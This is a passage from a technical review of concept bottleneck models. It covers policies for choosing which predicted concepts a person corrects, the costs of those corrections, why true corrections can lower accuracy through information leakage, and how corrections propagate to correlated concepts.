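On CUB, Shin and colleagues used an oracle to correct the concepts predicted by an independently trained model. Halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with UCP. After 20 corrections, random selection had reduced the error by less than 4 percentage points and UCP by more than 16. LCP did very well on every dataset, so a policy that is better at guessing where g is wrong could save even more corrections.

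The advantage over random selection shrinks when the oracle corrects whole concept groups. Random selection then needed 11 of the 28 groups to halve the error, and UCP needed 7. The groups contain four concepts on average, so 11 random groups contain about 44 concepts, almost the same number as when random selection picked concepts singly. Seven groups contain about 28 concepts, more than twice as many as UCP needed when it could pick them singly. A group's score is the average of its members' scores, and Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging hides some of the differences between concepts. CCTP no longer beat random selection.

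The group figures are probably more realistic for a person. Someone who looks at a wing can see which colours in the group apply, so separate questions about black, brown and red would be tedious. By those figures, a good policy saves four questions out of eleven, which is useful but much less than the drop from 43 to 12 suggests.

These tests gave every photograph the same number of corrections. A hospital with a day's scans to review could instead share one budget of corrections across the batch and use most of it on the hard cases. If one scan has six uncertain findings and another has none, six corrections do more good if they all go to the first scan than if they are split evenly. Shin and colleagues found that a shared budget was at least as effective as a separate budget for each photograph, and usually more so. CCTP gained little from sharing. A shared budget requires all the inputs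 to be available together, so a clinic that needs an answer for each patient on arrival can't use it in this form.

In the Sudoku test in *Measuring What Matters*, a person checks concepts only on the boards where the model abstained. This concentrates human effort similarly but doesn't require a batch.

The choice of policy also affects the comparison between soft and hard concepts. Hard concepts usually start with lower accuracy, but Shin and colleagues found that this gap closed much faster under UCP than under random selection. A comparison that corrects randomly selected concepts can therefore make hard concepts look worse than they would with a sensible policy.

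### CooP and the Skyline

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a policy called CooP, short for Cooperative Prediction, that combines uncertainty, influence and cost. After every answer, it calculates a score for each remaining concept:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept, as in UCP. Influence concerns the label k that the model currently considers most likely:

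influence = |E[p(k | concept = v)] − p(k)|

E averages over the possible values v of the concept, weighted by g's probabilities. CooP scales each of the three terms to between 0 and 1 and tunes their weights on a validation set. It also recalibrates g's probabilities, so that concepts predicted at 80% are present about 80% of the time. CooP needed less than 20% of the validation set to reach its best performance on CUB.

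The influence formula takes the absolute value after averaging, so rises and falls in the label's probability can cancel. In the three-concept example, learning b would lower the label's probability by 51 percentage points one time in five and raise it by 18 points the other four times. The average change is only 4 points, although either answer would change the prediction considerably. If the label's probability were a linear function of the concept, the changes would cancel completely and every concept would have zero influence. ECTP doesn't have this problem because a divergence is never negative. In the example, b still has the largest influence, at 0.04, compared with 0.009 for c and close to zero for a. If uncertainty and influence are each scaled to a maximum of 1 and weighted equally, b scores 1.72 and a about 1.

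The experiments used three datasets, with an oracle supplying the recorded values. The policy chose among the 28 groups on CUB and among ten graded findings on OAI. On CheXpert, the task was to tell normal chest x-rays from abnormal ones using 13 findings extracted from radiologists' reports. Because the label is "No Finding", a single confirmed abnormality should nearly determine the label, which makes the task easy once the oracle starts answering.

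Greedy beat random selection on all three datasets, and CooP beat Greedy. On CUB, uncertainty alone and influence alone each beat Greedy, and combining them did better than either. The paper's abstract reports a gain after five questions of 5–10% over "competitive baselines", but its results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order. The baselines might differ, since the paper also tests a learned policy. But the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy and shows the accuracies only as curves, so the ranking of the policies is better supported than either figure.

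The learned policy came from earlier research on active feature acquisition and used reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes. On CUB and OAI, it started poorly but improved quickly, and on OAI it slightly outperformed CooP after the first few questions. On CheXpert, it never beat random selection. It also needs a lot of data, and its designers must fix the trade-off between accuracy and cost during training. *Learning to Receive Help* instead uses a model called IntCEM, which learns its selection policy together with the concepts.

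To estimate how much room for improvement remained, *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* also tested a policy it calls the Skyline. For each test example, the Skyline tries correcting every remaining concept, compares the results with the true label and keeps the correction that helps most. It did noticeably better than CooP and every other policy on all three datasets, quickly approaching perfect scores.

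This gap overstates how much a better policy could gain. The Skyline can skip any true correction that would push the prediction towards the wrong label, and no policy that lacks the true label can do this reliably. A policy could still beat the Skyline, which selects one concept at a time and so can miss two corrections that help only in combination. Checking every order is impractical because 28 groups can be arranged in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways. Once the better corrections had run out, the Skyline was also left with ones that lowered accuracy. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes these drops in accuracy to the heuristic search and to concepts that were rare in the training data.

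### The cost of computing and of asking

ECTP and EUDTP have to run the label predictor many times. With k concepts, each criterion needs 2k runs to try both values of every concept, plus one run for the original prediction and one for the final label. Shin and colleagues write the total cost of n corrections as

τ_g + (2k + 2) τ_f + n τ_i

where τ_g and τ_f are the costs of running g and f once, and τ_i is the cost of one answer from a person. UCP and random selection need only two runs of f at most, whatever the number of concepts.

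On CUB, this difference hardly matters. Shin and colleagues measured about 19 milliseconds for g and 0.03 milliseconds for f on a graphics card. They estimated that a person takes 0.7 seconds per concept, by dividing the recorded annotation time for each group of concepts by the number of concepts in it. With 112 concepts, ECTP needs 226 runs of f, which take about 7 milliseconds, or 1% of the time a person needs for one concept. Random selection is better only when computing is expensive compared with human work, for example with a very large model and very cheap labour. Shin and colleagues consider this unrealistic when the person is an expert.

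Human effort varies much more from concept to concept. Almost anyone can see a pacemaker or other device on a chest x-ray, while some findings need a radiologist. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* used expert advice to assign CheXpert's concepts costs of 1, 3 or 10 according to difficulty. For CUB and OAI, it drew random costs between 1 and 7 and averaged the results over ten draws. CooP beat the other policies even when it ignored these costs, and did better still when it took them into account. The results with random costs show that CooP can adapt to different costs, but those costs don't reflect how hard the bird and knee concepts are to judge.

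Measuring effort by the number of questions can also make a policy look more efficient than it is if it picks questions that take longer to answer. Shin and colleagues used the recorded annotation time for each CUB concept and found that ECTP tended to begin with concepts that take people longer to annotate. It still beat random selection when effort was measured in annotation time.

CooP subtracts a concept's cost from its value. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), which describes a system that combines an image with answers to up to 32 concept questions, divides by the cost instead. It selects the question with the greatest expected drop in label entropy per unit of cost:

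[H(p) − Σₐ P(a) H(p after answer a)] / cost

The two approaches can rank questions differently. Suppose one question has a value of 0.1 and a cost of 1, and another has a value of 0.5 and a cost of 10. Division ranks the first question higher, at 0.1 per unit of cost against 0.05. With subtraction, the ranking depends on the weight γ. The second question scores higher when γ is 0.01, by 0.40 to 0.09, and the first scores higher when γ is 0.05, by 0.05 to 0. Division makes sense when many low-cost questions are available and their values add up. It works less well if only the high-cost question can settle the case, because a person may spend the whole budget before reaching it.

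### Asking about concepts in combination

Every criterion so far scores concepts one at a time. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) looks for small combinations of concepts instead. Its method, FIGS-BD, first rounds the concept values to 0 or 1. It then trains a set of decision trees whose summed outputs approximate the output of the original label predictor f. Each tree is at most three levels deep, so an input's path through it tests at most three concepts.

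For a new input, each tree contributes to the score of every label. FIGS-BD ranks the trees by how much the size of these contributions varies across labels, and the person checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path. Shen and colleagues reason that a contribution that varies widely is likely to decide between competing labels. For comparison, they also rank single concepts in a linear model by how much the size of weight times predicted value varies across labels. This is close to CCTP, which adds up the sizes instead.

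The trees are somewhat less accurate than the linear model they imitate. On CUB, the linear model got 79.8% of the species right and the trees 75.9%. On TravelingBirds, a version of CUB with different backgrounds in training and testing, the figures were 51.8% and 47.9%. With the dataset's recorded values as corrections, however, the trees overtook the linear model after three combinations on CUB and after one on TravelingBirds, where seven combinations brought them to the accuracy that the linear model reached after 30. Each combination can contain up to three concepts, so seven may require up to 21 answers. Shen and colleagues put the linear and random selections into batches of the same size to keep the comparison fair.

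Part of this advantage comes from the input values rather than the choice of concepts. The trees receive plain 0s and 1s, whereas the linear model receives Koh and colleagues' percentile values, which can make its predictions worse even when g was right. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues kept the linear model and changed only the policy that picked the concepts to correct. The trees' suggestions still beat the linear ranking by a wide margin.

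*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between choosing a concept and setting its value, and tests the combinations. Setting the concept to a hard value usually gave the best or nearly the best label accuracy. Keeping the new value within a range that is plausible under the model often gave better concept predictions. If a study changes both the selection policy and the replacement value at once, readers can't tell which one produced the gain.

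Shen and colleagues also tested two text tasks: sorting news articles by topic (AGNews) and predicting the star rating of restaurant reviews (CEBaB). GPT-4 generated the concepts and measured them in each text. Since these concepts had no human labels, three doctoral students annotated a small set of examples that the model had got wrong. Shen and colleagues then counted how many rounds of corrections each prediction needed to become correct. The trees needed the fewest rounds and left the fewest examples uncorrected, and the other policies also failed on every example the trees failed on. The linear policy did worse than random selection.

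In one example, a reviewer praised the food and service but wished the music had been quieter. The linear model predicted five stars instead of four because it relied too heavily on the concept "Customer Expectations", which the review didn't mention. The trees' first combination included that concept, overall satisfaction and service quality. Correcting all three fixed the rating, and no other policy succeeded on this review.

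The text experiment shows that a plausible ranking can be worse than no ranking, but the test is small. It also includes only examples the model got wrong, so it can't measure how often each policy would lead a person to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### Why no criterion always works

ECTP, EUDTP and CooP's influence score all give higher scores to questions that are expected to change the label prediction or make it more certain. None of their formulas includes the true label, so the scores don't distinguish changes that improve the prediction from changes that worsen it. In the three-concept example, about 0.12 of b's expected divergence of 0.18 comes from the case where b is absent, which would cut the positive label's probability from 56% to 5%. If this input is an unusual positive example without b, a correct answer about b, the concept ECTP ranks highest, would make the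 predicted label wrong.

EUDTP can even favour a question for the wrong reason. In the sparrow example, it correctly selects the throat first, but the throat's score comes entirely from the answer "not white", which has a 90% probability under the model and would make it more confident in the wrong species. The true answer, "white", corrects the label but raises its entropy from 0.45 to 0.56. Asking about the spot or the breast raises the expected entropy, so EUDTP scores either question below asking nothing.

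Choosing without the true label does little harm on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. If the labels to which f gives a 5% probability are right about 5% of the time, most large changes go in the right direction. How well the criteria work therefore depends on how well f handles corrected values, which varies with its training. On CUB, EUDTP beat random selection when Shin and colleagues trained the two parts independently, but it did worse than random with sequential or joint training. A likely reason is that f was trained on predicted concepts rather than true values, so its confidence after a correction is a poor guide. Even LCP may not be the best order under joint training, since fixing the largest concept error doesn't always reduce the label error.

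The best criterion also depends on the data. In Shin and colleagues' artificial data, EUDTP was the best usable criterion when classes came in groups of ten near-identical ones, but it was worse than random selection when no class closely resembled another. UCP fell behind the other criteria when the inputs were extremely noisy or when examples of the same class varied widely. Shin and colleagues suggest that once g is wrong very often, its uncertainty no longer indicates where its errors are. CCTP worked best when most concepts were absent, because the few present ones then determined the label. It lost its advantage as the share of present concepts approached half.

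ECTP performed best on SkinCon's skin photographs, but its advantage over random selection was smaller than on CUB. With sequential or joint training, correcting concepts on SkinCon increased the error regardless of the selection criterion.

Park compared three policies in November 2026. One uses expected information gain and, like EUDTP, selects the concept whose true value should reduce the label's entropy most. The table gives label accuracy after five oracle corrections for a stochastic CBM, which also adjusts its predictions for the uncorrected concepts after each correction.

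| Dataset | Random | Uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 61.4% | 62.0% | 68.6% |
| CUB | 76.1% | 87.9% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 71.4% | 78.7% |

Choosing concepts by uncertainty works best on CUB, while choosing them by information gain is clearly best on the other two datasets. In Park's main experiments, the same type of model started at about 71% on CIFAR-10. Against that baseline, five corrections chosen by uncertainty achieved almost nothing, and five random ones made the model worse. A policy chosen for its results on CUB would therefore have been a poor choice for CIFAR-10. Park's own model had the highest area under the curve with all three policies.

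*Seeing Is Not Enough* tries to limit the bias towards confident answers by changing its criterion once a candidate label passes a confidence threshold. Instead of the question with the largest drop in entropy, the system then selects the one whose likely answers differ most between the candidate and the average of the 32 other possible labels, again per unit of cost. If the candidate is wrong, this question has a good chance of exposing the mistake. The check still depends on the system's estimates of what each label's examples look like, so it offers less protection for an example that is unusual for its class.

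A criterion based on how much the label changes also won't prioritize a concept that f ignores. In the constrained robot model from *Measuring What Matters*, knees had a weight of zero, so ECTP would give them a score of zero. UCP would rank them near the top, even though correcting them wouldn't change the predicted label.

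## Why a true correction can make the prediction worse

Even the Skyline policy, which uses the right label to choose its corrections, ends with true corrections that lower accuracy. For a single input, this is sometimes unavoidable. For example, a few black terns have white underparts, which are evidence against the right species. Averaged over many inputs, the gains should be larger than the losses. If a label predictor made the best possible use of its inputs, an additional true fact could only help it on average.

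A correction replaces the predicted value given to the label predictor f, rather than adding a fact to what f already has. Accuracy can therefore fall because f processes the new value incorrectly, or because the old value contained useful information that the new one lacks.

### A concept that does not mean what its name says

On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues normally set λ, the weight of the concept loss in joint training, to 1. As a control, they trained a model with λ at 0.01, which gave errors in the grade far more weight than errors in the concepts. When the oracle replaced this model's concept values with the recorded ones, the error in the grade rose slightly.

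Koh and colleagues explain that the control model's concepts matched the true ones less well. In such a model, an output named "bone spur" might track general wear in the joint, because general wear is more useful for predicting the grade. The label predictor then learns a weight suited to general wear, but a radiologist who corrects the output enters a value for bone spurs alone. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with concept names attached to some of its hidden units.

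A model can score well on concept accuracy, the usual check for this problem, and still make worse predictions after a correction. If the validation images share a misleading pattern with the training images, a concept predictor that relies on the pattern will score well. Corrections can also fail to help when the concepts are accurate. On CUB, the joint model got 3.1% of concept values wrong, compared with 3.4% for the independent and sequential models, yet it was the only one of the three that corrections failed to improve. Its λ was 0.01, the same weight that gave poorly aligned concepts on the other dataset.

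### Values the label predictor did not see in training

The numbers used for "present" and "absent" may cause the joint bird model's problem. Its label predictor receives raw scores, so Koh and colleagues set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training scores if the concept is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. If 5% of the training scores for "black wing" are below −5 and 5% are above 3, a correction to "absent" sets the score to −5, a probability of 0.7%, and a correction to "present" sets it to 3, a probability of 95%.

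This percentile rule suits rare concepts less well than common ones. Each of the 112 CUB concepts occurs in at least ten of the 200 species, so the rarest are present in about 5% of the photographs. If g ranks the photographs perfectly for such a concept, the 95th percentile is roughly the lowest score it gives to any bird that has the concept. A user who confirms that the concept is present therefore lowers the score for almost every bird that g had already identified correctly, and f receives weaker evidence than before.

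Koh and colleagues rebuilt the joint model to pass on probabilities, so a correction can enter 0 or 1 without using the rule. They suspect its starting error was higher because squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 made training harder. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* keeps the raw scores in some of its models and uses +5 for "present" and −5 for "absent". These fixed values avoid the problem with rare concepts, but a score of 5 may still be unusual for a particular concept.

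A mismatch between training and corrected values can't explain every weak response to correction. On the knee x-rays, linear label predictors responded weakly even in the independently trained models, where they had learned from true values. One possible explanation is that the grade depends on combinations of findings in ways a linear layer can't represent. This limitation may matter little while the concept values are noisy, but it could matter more once they are exact.

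Independent training doesn't rule out worse predictions either. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues test models on sets of twelve handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, and the task is to predict whether their sum is at least half the maximum possible. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For the independently trained CBM, the score fell from 87.7% to 84.1% when an oracle corrected a quarter of the digits. It exceeded its starting value only when the oracle had corrected all of them, reaching 88.4%.

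Correcting some concepts but not related ones can also give f a combination of values that never occurs, a problem with its own remedies.

### How a correction erases useful information

Leakage is information in a concept's predicted value beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose that two species both have white throats and differ only in the bill, which is yellow in species A and black in species B. The concept list includes the throat but not the bill. During joint training, g can reduce the label loss by giving the throat a value of 0.9 when the bill is yellow and 0.7 when it is black. Both values round to "present", so the concept accuracy is perfect. The label predictor can then learn this rule:

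score for species A = 20 × throat − 16

The score is 2 for a yellow bill and −2 for a black one, so the model identifies both species correctly with 88% confidence.

A user looks at a bird of species B and confirms that its throat is white. The concept's value rises from 0.7 to 1, which raises the score from −2 to 4, and the model switches its prediction to species A with 98% confidence. The label is now wrong, even though the user was right and the model had already predicted the concept correctly. The same happens to every bird of species B, so if the two species are equally common, confirming the throat color cuts the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

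*In Defense of Information Leakage* defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the label.

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the example, the true throat value carries no information about the species because both have white throats, while the predicted value carries one bit, which is enough to tell them apart. In real models the representations are continuous and often have many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate how much information they carry.

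A model has more to gain from leakage when important concepts are missing from its list. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this case in the IntCEM paper by keeping only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. The table shows species accuracy as an oracle corrected randomly chosen concept groups.

| Model | No corrections | 25% of groups | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, raw scores | 68.4% | 63.0% | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.3% |
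| Joint CBM, probabilities | 59.7% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 71.5% | 76.7% |
| Independent CBM | 44.8% | 48.2% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding model | 75.5% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 86.9% | 91.5% |
| IntCEM | 74.7% | 78.3% | 85.9% | 91.7% | 96.5% |

The joint model with raw scores lost 12 points of accuracy by the halfway mark and ended below where it started, even with every concept correct. Its results varied by about seven points between training runs, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The percentile rule probably contributes to the loss, since the joint model with probabilities never lost accuracy. But it can't be the whole cause, because the same kind of model rose from 78.2% to 95.0% on the full list of 112 concepts.

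Leakage may also explain why true corrections increased the error on SkinCon after sequential or joint training. Shin and colleagues tried concept-loss weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 for the joint models, with either raw scores or probabilities, and corrections improved none of them. The model with raw scores already had a low error before any correction. This would fit leakage if its concept values contained extra information about whether the skin disease was malignant, which the corrections then removed. Shin and colleagues did not measure leakage and offer it only as a hypothesis, along with the short concept list and the nature of the dataset.

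### Parts that are out of view

Predictions can also get worse when people follow the common convention of entering 0 for a part that is out of view, which Shin and colleagues call nullifying void concepts.

The convention of setting hidden concepts to 0 was tested on CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. The species error kept rising as the oracle entered more values, even though there was nothing to correct, and ended at more than seven times its starting level. The rise disappeared when the oracle didn't set hidden concepts to 0.

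Suppose the model from earlier is given a photograph of a white-throated sparrow taken from behind, and g infers from the rest of the plumage that the throat is probably white. g outputs 0.9 for the throat, 0.8 for the yellow spot and 0.1 for the streaked breast. The score is 2.7 + 1.6 − 0.2 − 2.5 = 1.6, and the model correctly predicts white-throated sparrow with a probability of 83%. A user who can't see the throat enters 0. The score drops to −1.1 and the probability to 25%.

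When an interface has no option for "I can't see it", a user who means only that ends up giving a false answer. Koh and colleagues avoided this by using CUB's records of which parts are visible and leaving the model's predictions unchanged for the others. Software in a clinic would need an "unknown" button that also leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Removing the leakage

Researchers all want to fix misread values and hidden parts, but they disagree about leakage because a model that leaks is often more accurate before anyone corrects its predicted concepts.

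Hard concepts can remove some leakage. In the two-species example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so f never learns to rely on the difference, and confirming the throat doesn't change the prediction. But the model can then only guess between the two species. Some leakage can also remain, because a jointly trained g can mark an absent concept as present if that helps f predict the label.

Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose separate scores for leakage about the label and leakage about other concepts, and give guidelines for reducing both. They find that concept embedding models leak information about other concepts as well as the label information these models are designed to let through.

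Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to reduce leakage without giving up soft concepts. They add a penalty to the training of existing models, based on the idea that a good internal summary keeps what predicts the answer and discards the rest. The training objective, which they maximise, is

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z is the network's internal features, C is the concept values and Y is the label. The last term penalises information about the image in the concept values, and Galliamov and colleagues set β to 0.5. They test two versions of the penalty. One replaces the information terms with bounds built from prediction losses and the entropy of the concepts, and the other estimates I(X; C) directly.

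The Oracle Impurity Score measures leakage by estimating how much extra information each concept's representation contains about the other concepts. On CUB, the penalty cut this score from 4.7% to 2.0% for a soft, jointly trained CBM and from 8.7% to about 6.1% for IntCEM. Species accuracy rose by about two points in both cases, to 72.7% and 77.8%. Hard concepts alone lowered the score only slightly, to 4.3% after joint training. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts raised the soft model's score from 4.7% to 16.3%, which supports the view that models leak more when their concept lists are incomplete.

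The penalised models also gained accuracy steadily as an oracle corrected more concept groups, while the soft joint CBM without the penalty lost accuracy partway through. On AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, the soft joint model without the penalty started at 87.6% accuracy but averaged 84.8% over the correction steps. With the penalty, it started at 87.8% and averaged 91.5%. The CUB averages are harder to interpret, because the penalised model averaged 65.6%, below its reported starting accuracy of 72.7%, which would be impossible if its accuracy only rose.

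It is less clear that the penalty works by removing leakage. In the two-species example, the hidden bill colour adds one bit to I(C; Y) and one bit to I(X; C). With β at 0.5, the gain outweighs the penalty, so the objective as written would keep this leak. The penalty mainly discourages information about the image that doesn't help with the label. Galliamov and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectation, that the penalised models retained more information about the image than plain CBMs did, as well as more about the label. Since the impurity score measures information about other concepts, a lower score doesn't show that task leakage fell.

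### The case for keeping it

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, lead author of the concept embedding model and IntCEM papers, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage* that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. The argument starts from the premise that most real concept lists are incomplete, because people rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need and labelling them is expensive. If the listed concepts don't determine the label, a model that uses nothing else can't match an ordinary network. A useful model must therefore get the missing information from the image by some other route.

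The position paper calls leakage "benign" when it meets two conditions. It divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes and a remainder, R, that a correction leaves alone. The first condition, sufficiency, is that R contains everything the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The second, localisation, is that what a concept reveals about the label is stored in the part that a correction changes. In the two-species example, the bill colour would be stored in a separate number, so confirming the white throat would leave the bill colour intact.

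To encourage this arrangement, the paper adds a term to the training loss that measures the label loss when every concept is set to its true value. This term penalises a model that predicts badly after a person has corrected every concept. The main test uses a hybrid CBM on the 22-concept version of CUB. Its label predictor receives the 22 named concepts plus 500 numbers that the network can use to encode any information.

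Before any correction, the hybrid model got 73.3% of the species right, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, though the two were almost equally good at predicting the concepts. The hybrid model also had a larger area under the intervention curve, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts correct. Without the extra loss term, corrections had little effect on large hybrid models on this task, or on some other leaky designs.

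Critics of leakage also say it makes a model harder to interpret. The paper argues that this claim cannot be tested until someone defines interpretability, and compares what f relies on in the hybrid and independent models. For each species, it lists the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

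This comparison leaves out the many smaller weights, which can matter a lot together. Since both models predict the named concepts about equally well, most of the 26-point difference in accuracy must come from the 500 unnamed numbers. So for a large share of the birds, a user can neither read nor correct the information that decides the prediction. The paper accepts that such explanations are partial, but notes that without leakage they would be no more complete and the predictions would be wrong far more often.

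The defence also works only for designs in which the leaked information survives a correction. In the paper's test on a version of AwA2 with nine of its 85 concepts, ordinary joint CBMs trained with the extra loss term beat independent CBMs before any correction. But they lost accuracy as the oracle corrected concepts, because overwriting a concept's single number destroys any leaked information it carried.

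In an embedding model, the vector that a correction selects still comes from the image, so leaked information can remain. In the table above, with all 22 concepts correct, the plain CBMs reached at most 77% accuracy, while the embedding model reached 91.5% and IntCEM, which receives corrections during training, reached 96.5%. The extra accuracy probably comes from information in the vectors about the other 90 concepts.

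Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured leakage in both embedding models with the Oracle Impurity Score. IntCEM leaked more on four of five tasks, including the full CUB (45.9% against 42.5%) and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs (50.9% against 40.6%). It also gained more from corrections on all five. They suggest that IntCEM learns to exploit leaked information during training. The evidence is only a correlation, however, and the fifth task is an exception. On the 22-concept CUB, IntCEM leaked less than the ordinary embedding model (38.8% against 42.1%) and still gained more.

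### When the leaked information is wrong

Leaked information that survives a correction does so even when it is misleading. Suppose an x-ray is noisy but still readable. Corrections should be especially valuable here, because the radiologist can make out findings that the model gets wrong. In a plain CBM, correcting every concept completely removes the effect of the noise, because f then receives the same values as for a clean x-ray. In an embedding model, the correction selects a vector that the network computed from the noisy pixels.

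Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They compared clean test photographs with noisy ones, which differ from anything in the training data. After the oracle had corrected every concept, plain CBMs were equally accurate on both sets, but concept embedding models were still much less accurate on the noisy photographs. A projection of the embedding models' internal values showed that noisy and clean photographs still formed separate clusters after these corrections.

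One proposed minimum standard for any model that accepts corrections is that, after a person has supplied some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only those concepts. If it falls short, the user would do better to ignore the image and reason from the corrected concepts alone.

Their own design, MixCEM, tries to use leaked information only when it is likely to be reliable. For each concept it learns a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image. It also computes a residual for each from the image and adds it to the fixed vector after scaling it down:

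vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(p̂)) × residual

Here p̂ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H is its entropy in bits, which ranges from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when p̂ = 0.5. If the model predicts a white throat with 95% probability, the entropy is 0.29 and 71% of the residual gets through. At 60%, the entropy is 0.97 and only 3% gets through. This helps with noisy images because models tend to be less certain about the concepts in them, so a correction selects something close to a fixed vector, much as it would in a plain CBM.

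MixCEM's training also prepares f to work without the residuals. One loss term trains f to predict the label from the fixed vectors alone, given the true concepts. Training also switches off residuals at random, and at test time the model averages its predictions over 50 such random selections. After training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recalibrate the concept probabilities, since the scaling depends on them.

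Before corrections, MixCEM was about as accurate on clean images as the ordinary embedding model, scoring 76.5% against 76.7% on CUB and 88.7% against 90.1% on the nine-concept AwA2. The test for leakage poisoning replaced a share of the pixel values with extreme ones. On the noisy nine-concept AwA2, corrected MixCEMs outperformed corrected embedding models by up to about 48% and IntCEMs by up to about 41%. MixCEM was the only design with a route for leaked information that usually met the minimum standard, though it fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to unreliable concept labels in both datasets. MixCEM also had an advantage on blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

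Corrections matter in this setting because even mild noise sharply lowers accuracy. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy on the 22-concept CUB before any correction was 29.7%, down from 74.5% on clean photographs. The ordinary embedding model's accuracy fell to 24.1%.

MixCEM also did better than IntCEM on TravelingBirds, where the background is the misleading information. With an incomplete concept list and every listed concept corrected, MixCEM was more than ten points more accurate than IntCEM on the changed backgrounds. With the complete list and no corrections, ProbCBM did better than both. ProbCBM's fixed vectors leave less room for the background to influence the label.

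The scaling depends on the model being uncertain when an image is unusual. If it is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar photograph, most of the misleading residual still gets through, and correcting the concept doesn't remove it. When the concept list is incomplete, corrected MixCEMs also don't always regain the accuracy they have on clean images, because the list leaves out some of the information needed for the prediction. And if an x-ray is too degraded for the radiologist to read a finding, nobody can supply the correction that would limit the damage.

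## Updating correlated concepts after a correction

A correct intervention can also achieve little because it fixes only one of several related errors. Suppose strong light bleaches a photograph of a blackbird, and g predicts a white crown, a white throat and black underparts. A user changes the crown to black. In a standard CBM, the predicted throat stays white, even though almost every training bird with a black crown and black underparts also has a black throat. The label predictor f then receives a combination that may not match any species it was trained on, and the user has to correct the throat as well.

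The throat doesn't change because a standard CBM treats the concepts as independent once the image is known:

p(other concepts | image, corrected concepts) = p(other concepts | image)

This makes corrections slow, because g's errors tend to cluster in the same photographs. A plain CBM trained in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) got 96.4% of the concept values on CUB right. It got all 112 values right in 36.4% of photographs, compared with the 1.6% expected if its errors had been independent. The other photographs therefore contained about six errors each, on average. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that an oracle had to correct an average of 13 concept groups per photograph to raise a CBM's accuracy on CUB from about 68% to 90%.

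Propagation means using a corrected concept to update the uncorrected ones. It can reduce the number of answers a person must give before the model reaches the accuracy it has when every concept is correct. If f stays the same, propagation can't raise that accuracy, because nothing is left to update once every concept is correct.

### Predicting the concepts in a chain

Predicting concepts independently can also produce impossible combinations. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of "fur" and "scales". If g predicts a 50% probability of each from a blurred photograph, a model that samples hard concepts separately will assign both to the animal in a quarter of its samples. When f is trained on true concepts, its training data contains no animals with both.

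Correcting a whole concept group solves this problem for options of the same attribute, such as wing colours. It doesn't help with relations between groups, such as the crown and the throat. Havasi and colleagues therefore built an autoregressive CBM, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses each value to predict the next:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1})

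Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. A correction updates later concepts in the chain in the same way, but updating earlier ones takes an extra step. The model samples 200 complete sets of concepts, with the corrected ones fixed at the person's values. It then weights each set by the probability of those values given the concepts that came before them.

Suppose the throat comes before the crown in the chain, and the model draws a white throat in 70% of its samples and a black one in 30%. Its predicted probability of a black crown is 10% after a white throat and 80% after a black one. When a user enters "black crown", the white-throated samples get a total weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the black-throated ones get 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability of a white throat falls from 70% to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or about 23%.

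On CUB, adding the chain to a hard CBM raised the share of photographs with every concept right from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. Havasi and colleagues also used hospital records, where the model predicts an early-warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both measures rose by about two points on this dataset. When an oracle corrected concept groups, the autoregressive model had the highest label accuracy on both datasets.

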